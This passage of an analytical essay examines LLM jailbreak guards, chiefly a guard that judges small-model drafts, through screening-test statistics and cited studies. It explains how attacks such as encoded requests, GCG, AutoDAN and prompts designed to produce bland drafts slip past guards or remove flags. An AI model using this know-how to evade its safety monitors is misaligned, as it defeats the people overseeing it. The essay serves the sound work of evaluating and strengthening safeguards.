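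Forecasts are less dependable when they concern an agent's actions. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, gave agents forecasts of what their next action might lead to. In one arrangement the agent could ask for a forecast and ignore it. In the other, the system checked actions before they ran and blocked any that the forecast marked as unsafe, and the agent had to propose another. The table gives a score out of 100 for following safety rules in office-style computer tasks, and the percentage of simulated household tasks that the agent completed with confirmed safety:

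| | Computer tasks: no forecast | Advice | Veto | Household tasks: no forecast | Advice | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 23.0% | 24.2% | 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 20.4% | 20.0% | 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 28.3% | 28.9% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 27.5% | 22.0% | 26.0% |

The veto improved safety for all four models in the computer tasks but for only one in the household tasks. Advice made two models less safe in the computer tasks. Some of the differences are probably due to chance. GPT-5.6-Terra never requested a forecast in the household tasks, yet its result under the advice arrangement was 5.5 points lower than without forecasts. The veto also used about six times as many tokens as running without forecasts in the computer tasks, and three times as many in the household tasks.

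Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the content of the forecasts mattered, using Qwen3.5-27B in the computer tasks. When they replaced the explanations with irrelevant text, the safety score rose by another 3.5 points, while the task completion score fell by 10.5. When they reversed the forecasts, safety reached 90.1 and task completion dropped to 13.7. Because an agent that gets almost nothing done breaks few rules, part of the safety gain from a veto can come from the extra blocking rather than from the content of the forecast. A similar control for the draft guard could give it drafts written for other prompts.

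When the researchers ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and reported what actually happened, the safety score was 84.7, about the same as with ordinary forecasts. A safe action can still be followed by an unsafe one, and forecasts that looked several steps ahead often missed the later risks. A forecast of no risk could also do harm. In one recorded case, it reassured the agent, which went ahead without checking further.

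## Whether the draft guard behaves like a parallel test

Under the either-positive rule, a second test can only add positives. If a woman's HPV test is positive, a normal smear does not cancel the result. Cai and colleagues' draft guard does not work this way because it replaces the prompt-only guard. If LlamaGuard 2 flags too few of the drafts, the prompt goes through, even if the guard would have blocked it based on the prompt alone.

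### Flags that the drafts can remove

A very small draft model may respond to a disguised request with harmless chatter or garbled text, and the guard may then rate the whole exchange as safe. The design handles one kind of harmless draft by counting a refusal as a warning, but it counts a draft that wanders off the subject as safe. Real replies can have the same effect. In a few of FreoStream's tests, more attacks succeeded once a guard could read the reply.

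Overall miss rates do not show how often this happens. Here are two invented sets of results for 1,000 jailbreaks:

| | No flags removed | Some flags removed |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by the prompt-only guard | 284 | 284 |
| Missed by the prompt-only guard, caught by the draft guard | 64 | 100 |
| Caught by the prompt-only guard, missed by the draft guard | 0 | 36 |
| Missed by the draft guard | 220 | 220 |
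| Missed by both | 220 | 184 |

Both columns give the draft guard a miss rate of 22%. But if an operator ran both guards and blocked a prompt whenever either flagged it, the miss rate would be 22% in one column and 18.4% in the other. Keeping the prompt-only verdict would add only one reading by LlamaGuard 2 to the 20 it already does. With a specificity of 0.98 for each guard, the pair would block between 2% and 4% of harmless prompts, depending on how much their false alarms overlap.

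A guard can also fail in the opposite way, by ignoring the reply. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) tested a guard on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe. After its first round of training, the guard judged both replies correctly in only 13.9% of pairs. It flagged both in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%, so its verdict usually depended on the prompt. In its training data, 98% of the unsafe replies were harmful from the first token, so it could do well without reading further. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) found a similar pattern in a top-performing guard, which was more likely to label a reply harmful if the prompt was harmful, whatever the reply contained.

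This tendency would make drafts nearly useless for catching missed prompts. In the pairs where the HaloGuard model cleared the safe reply, it flagged the unsafe one only about a quarter of the time (13.9 ÷ 54.3). Lenin and colleagues then trained it on 106,043 more replies designed to correct the problem, and false positives fell by 38%. The draft has at least some effect on LlamaGuard 2, which often gave different verdicts on drafts written for the same prompt.

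### The best possible use of two signals

Removing a flag is not always a mistake. A classic result in statistics, the Neyman-Pearson lemma, identifies the best way to combine evidence when there is a limit on false alarms. List the possible combinations of results in order of their likelihood ratios, and flag them from the top down until the false alarms reach the limit. No other rule based on the same results catches more cases without raising more false alarms. (Reaching the limit exactly may require flagging a random share of the people with the last combination.)

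For the independent tests A and B from the start, the list looks like this:

| Results | Share of ill people | Share of healthy people | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 56% | 0.1% | 560 |
| Only B positive | 14% | 1.9% | 7.4 |
| Only A positive | 24% | 4.9% | 4.9 |
| Neither positive | 6% | 93.1% | 0.06 |

Flagging only the top row is the both-positive rule. Flagging the top two rows relies on test B alone, and flagging the top three is the either-positive rule. Barreno, Cárdenas and Tygar prove in *Optimal ROC Curve for a Combination of Classifiers* that the both-positive and either-positive rules always appear in this list if the tests have independent errors and do better than chance.

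With correlated errors, neither rule may be optimal. Barreno and colleagues give an example that I can restate with two tests called C and D:

| Results | Share of ill people | Share of healthy people | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only C positive | 37.5% | 10% | 3.75 |
| Both positive | 32.5% | 10% | 3.25 |
| Neither positive | 20% | 50% | 0.40 |
| Only D positive | 10% | 30% | 0.33 |

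Test D is slightly better than chance, since it flags 42.5% of ill people and 40% of healthy ones. Yet among people who are positive on C, a positive result on D makes illness a little less likely. Flagging people who are positive on C and negative on D catches 37.5% of the ill, while flagging people who are positive on both catches 32.5%, and the two rules produce the same number of false alarms.

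McIntosh and Pepe (2002), in *Combining several screening tests*, extend the argument to markers measured on a scale. They show that no score based on the markers detects more cases at a given false-positive rate than the probability of disease given all the markers. By the same reasoning, a guard that calculated the true probability of harm from the prompt and the drafts would catch at least as many harmful prompts as any either-positive pair with the same specificity. Such a guard would sometimes clear a prompt that it would have flagged without the drafts.

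The published draft guard doesn't follow the likelihood-ratio rule, because it applies the same 15% threshold to every prompt. The rule would require fewer flagged drafts for a prompt that already looked suspicious. Using the earlier figures for LlamaGuard 2, a flag on the prompt alone has a likelihood ratio of about 36 (0.716 ÷ 0.02), and a clear verdict has a ratio of 0.29. Suppose that a vote by the drafts to block has a ratio of 20, a vote to pass has a ratio of 0.5, and the two sources of evidence are independent. A flagged prompt whose drafts vote to pass then has a combined ratio of 18, and a cleared prompt whose drafts vote to block has a combined ratio of 5.8. The draft guard would pass the first prompt and block the second, even though the first is more suspicious.

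The either-positive rule still has a practical advantage when someone is trying to defeat the guard, because a bland draft cannot remove a flag. The likelihood-ratio rule depends on how often each combination of results occurs, which Barreno and colleagues estimate by counting combinations in past data. Attackers can change those frequencies. If bland drafts were a sign of harmless prompts in the past data, an attacker can write prompts that produce bland drafts.

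### What a draft can add to the prompt

A blood test can add facts that a doctor cannot get from a patient's symptoms, because two patients with the same symptoms may have different blood. A draft has no comparable source of new facts. The draft model sees only the prompt, so two identical prompts produce drafts with the same probabilities, whatever their senders intend. The likelihood ratio for a prompt and its draft together is:

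[P(prompt | harmful) × P(draft | prompt)] ÷ [P(prompt | harmless) × P(draft | prompt)]

The probability of the draft cancels, which leaves the ratio for the prompt alone. A guard that read prompts perfectly would therefore gain nothing from drafts. This is a case of the data processing inequality, the theorem that no computation on data can increase the information it carries about something else.

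The target model's real reply also adds no information about the prompt, but an operator has to look at it to know whether that particular reply is harmful.

Even so, an imperfect reader can benefit from a second look at old evidence. A second radiologist sees the same mammogram as the first and still finds about a third of the cancers that the first missed. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) explains how this kind of gain is possible. It measures how much a piece of data helps an observer who can use only a limited set of prediction methods. An encrypted message carries as much information as the original text, because unlimited computation could decrypt it, but a real reader can use almost none of that information until the message is decrypted.

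A draft may do the same for a guard. If a jailbreak hides a request for malware inside a long role-play and the draft model starts writing the malware, the guard no longer has to work out what the role-play is asking for. In Xu and colleagues' framework, the benefit is:

usable information added by the draft = lowest average loss using the prompt − lowest average loss using the prompt and the draft

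The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the guard assigned to the correct label. Suppose a prompt is harmful and the guard puts the probability of harm at 0.2 before reading a draft and 0.8 afterwards. Its loss falls from 2.3 bits to 0.3, a gain of 2 bits. If a bland draft instead moves the estimate from 0.8 to 0.2, the gain is −2 bits. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that the gain can be negative for a single case, which means the model would have done better without the input.

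In Xu and colleagues' theory, the average gain from an extra input cannot be negative, but only because they assume that the observer can ignore that input and picks the best available method. Cai and colleagues used LlamaGuard 2, a fixed model, without retraining it on drafts. Nothing guarantees that it ignores misleading drafts, so seeing drafts could make it perform worse on average against some attacks.

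The cancellation argument assumes that the guard has the true probabilities in the formula, which a real guard does not. A draft can therefore help if the draft model has learned something that the guard has not. For example, a prompt might use a slang word for a drug that is unfamiliar to the guard. If the draft explains how to make the drug, it gives the guard the word's meaning, which came from the draft model's training data and was not in the prompt. This probably matters little for the published system, in which the draft models are about 60 times smaller than the guard. Their main advantage is more likely that they will continue almost any text.

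An experiment could separate the two explanations. If drafts help mainly by supplying missing knowledge, drafts from a model trained on different data should help more than drafts from the language model the guard was built on. If they help by doing some of the computation the guard would otherwise have to do, both kinds should help, and so should other ways of applying more computation to the prompt, such as having the guard reason in writing before it gives a verdict.

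### One correlation helps and the other hurts

"Correlation" can mean two things here. The first is that the draft model may give harmful answers to the same prompts as the target model, which helps the defender. The second is that the guard may miss harm in a draft for the same reason it missed harm in the prompt, which hurts the defender.

A simple model keeps them apart. Let m be the miss rate of the prompt-only guard. Let t be the chance that a missed prompt produces a revealing draft, and r the chance that the guard then flags it. If the operator keeps the prompt-only verdict and adds the draft check under the either-positive rule:

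remaining miss rate = m(1 − tr)

The product tr is the share of the prompt-only guard's misses that the draft check catches. The table uses 0.284 for m, the measured miss rate for AutoDAN prompts aimed at Llama-3-70B. The values of t and r are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

| | r = 0.9 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0.2 | 0.233 | 0.256 | 0.270 |
| t = 0.6 | 0.131 | 0.199 | 0.241 |

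Raising t from 0.2 to 0.6 removes 10 more jailbreaks per 100 when r is 0.9, but only 3 more when r is 0.25, because a more revealing draft helps less if the guard often fails to recognise what it reads.

An r of 0.9 is probably optimistic. In *ExpGuard* (2026), the original Llama Guard missed an average of 40.5% of harmful prompts and 58.2% of harmful replies across several public test collections. A stronger guard, Aegis-Guard-D, missed 16.2% and 20.7%. The two guards therefore flagged 42% and 79% of harmful replies, and each would probably flag a smaller share of replies to prompts it had already missed. Drafts from a tiny model may also be harder to judge than ordinary replies because they are often incoherent.

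The formula counts every harmful prompt equally, so it doesn't show why transfer matters. Suppose that the prompt-only guard misses 284 jailbreaks, of which the target model answers 142 and refuses 142. Let r be 0.9 and let 40% of the 284 produce revealing drafts:

| | Revealing drafts where the target answers | Revealing drafts where it refuses | Harmful answers that reach users |
|---|---|---|---|
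| Draft model tends to fail where the target fails | 60% | 20% | 65 |
| No relationship | 40% | 40% | 91 |
| Draft model tends to fail where the target refuses | 20% | 60% | 116 |

The guards miss 182 prompts in every row, but the number of harmful answers nearly doubles from the top row to the bottom. A measure that counts all jailbreak prompts, like Cai and colleagues' defense failure rate, would give the three systems the same score.

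If the draft check replaces the prompt-only verdict, as in the published design, the formula needs another term for removed flags. With w as the share of the prompt-only guard's catches that the draft guard lets through:

miss rate of the draft guard = m(1 − tr) + (1 − m)w

Because 1 − m is larger than m here, a small w can undo much of the gain. If t is 0.2 and r is 0.9, the drafts prevent 5.1 misses per 100 jailbreaks, but a w of 7% adds 5 new ones.

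### What the overall miss rates can and cannot show

Given Cai and colleagues' average reductions in miss rate, tr is at least 0.57 for GCG and at least 0.08 for AutoDAN, because the miss rate can fall only if the draft guard catches prompts that the prompt-only guard misses. So for GCG, drafts reveal many of the harmful prompts that the prompt-only guard misses, and the draft guard recognises most of those.

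The upper limit is much less informative. In the invented example above, the guards miss 284 and 220 jailbreaks out of 1,000, and the number that both miss could be anywhere from 0 to 220. The draft guard might therefore catch anywhere from 100% down to 23% of the prompt-only guard's misses.

Nor can an operator estimate t from the draft model's average performance on jailbreaks. What matters is how it does on the prompts that the guard misses, and those may be harder than average for both. Suppose half of all jailbreaks use a simple disguise and half encode the request:

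| | Missed by the prompt-only guard | Chance of a revealing draft | Missed after the draft check (r = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple disguise | 10% | 80% | 2.8% |
| Encoded request | 46.8% | 5% | 44.7% |
| All jailbreaks | 28.4% | 42.5% | 23.7% |

Putting the average chance of 42.5% into the formula gives an expected miss rate of 17.5%. The true rate is 23.7%, because only 18% of the prompts that the guard misses produce revealing drafts. If an attacker switches entirely to encoded requests, the drafts help with almost none of them.

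This danger is realistic. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 guards and found that encoding a request, for example with a Caesar cipher, reduced their accuracy more than any other type of attack. This held for prompts, written reasoning and final replies. A model with 125 million parameters is unlikely to decode a request that an 8-billion-parameter guard cannot, but the target model may decode it and answer. Some guards read encoded text well, as Llama Guard 4 did in the GuardrailAgent tests. If the drafting model cannot read the code, such a guard would have to consider 20 nonsensical drafts alongside a prompt it had already understood.

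### Shared errors among language models

Using different models for different jobs might reduce the overlap in their errors. Several studies have measured how often language models make the same mistakes, but none tested jailbreak guards.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared language models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Agreement was higher when two models came from the same company, shared an architecture or were both accurate.

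These percentages do not translate directly to guards. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models agree on questions that both got wrong. A guard can be wrong about a harmful prompt only by calling it safe, so two guards that are both wrong always agree. The relevant figure for guards is how often both miss the same harmful prompt, which Kim and colleagues' measure does not provide.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) comes closer, because its measure also counts how often two models are right or wrong together and corrects for chance agreement. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Goel and colleagues also had models judge whether other models' answers were correct. All nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, after allowing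 for differences in accuracy.

The draft model should resemble the target so that it fails on the same prompts, but differ from the guard so that it doesn't share the guard's mistakes. This is hard to achieve because the guard and target often come from the same family, as LlamaGuard 2 and Llama-3-70B do. A tiny, older model would probably share fewer mistakes with either but understand fewer prompts.

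Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied yes-or-no verdicts, which are more like a guard's. They had 15 models judge whether statements were true and recorded how often two models accepted the same false one. With one kind of probe reading the models' internal activations, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, the correlation also fell, but the share that both accepted rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

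A lower correlation reduces only the covariance and leaves the product of the two miss rates unchanged. If the less correlated test also makes more mistakes alone, the rate at which both tests miss may not fall at all. In the same study, probes jointly accepted fewer false statements than the models' written answers did (9.1% against 13.3%), entirely because the probes were more accurate. Replacing LlamaGuard 2 with a more accurate guard might therefore prevent more misses than finding a draft model with unrelated errors.

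### The missing experiment

No published experiment shows what share of the jailbreaks missed by the prompt-only guard are caught by the draft guard. Measuring this requires four counts from the same cases, as it does for two medical tests: the jailbreaks caught by both guards, by the prompt-only guard alone, by the draft guard alone, and by neither. Readers could then calculate tr, the share of flags removed, phi, and the miss rate of an either-positive pair.

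The prompts should be attacks that drew a harmful answer from the target model, so that a prompt the model refused cannot count as a miss. Many experiments instead run a new attack against each safeguard. As Alotaibi and Ahmed point out, this shows whether an attacker can get the same harmful answer past both safeguards, but not whether a single prompt would get past both.

The prompts should also be new. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that Qwen3Guard-8B correctly classified 85.3% of the prompts in the full test set but only 33.8% of those that did not come from public collections. If a guard has seen similar prompts in training, it will miss too few for the drafts to catch, and the experiment will understate how much drafts help against unfamiliar attacks.

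Researchers could give both guards the same false-positive rate by setting each one's threshold to block, say, 1% of a separate collection of harmless prompts, including some that look harmful. WildGuard missed almost no GCG or AutoDAN prompts in the SelfGrader tests, but it cleared only 77% of harmless prompts with alarming wording, such as a question about killing a mosquito, according to *Safety Reconstructed* (2026). In an experiment with seven safeguards, Alotaibi and Ahmed set their thresholds to block 1% of general instructions and found that the rate was different on other collections of harmless prompts.

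The experiment would need roughly 385 missed prompts to estimate tr to within about 5 percentage points, which means roughly 1,350 successful attacks if the guard misses 28.4% of them. It would need more if many of the prompts are versions of the same request, because their results are not independent. Some requests are easier to get answered, and in Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests the results of two runs of the same attack on an unprotected model were correlated, with a phi of 0.62. The analysis should therefore break the results down by request and by attack method.

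Two comparisons would show whether the content of the drafts matters. In one, the guard would read drafts written for other prompts. In the other, it would read no drafts but use about the same amount of computation, perhaps to reason about the prompt before giving a verdict. If the guard did as well in either case as it does with the real drafts, the gain would not come from what the draft model wrote about the prompt.

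Finally, someone would have to attack the draft guard directly. Cai and colleagues describe how an attacker could search for prompts that make a harmful answer more likely from the target and less likely from the draft model. They argue that this would be difficult because the models divide text into different tokens. This hinders GCG, which changes a prompt token by token, more than a method like AutoDAN, which can rearrange whole sentences and needs only a score from each model. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran a search of this kind against the seven safeguards in their experiment, taking each one into account. When they attacked the safeguards as a single system, more attacks succeeded than measurements of each safeguard alone had predicted, wherever the data were precise enough to tell.
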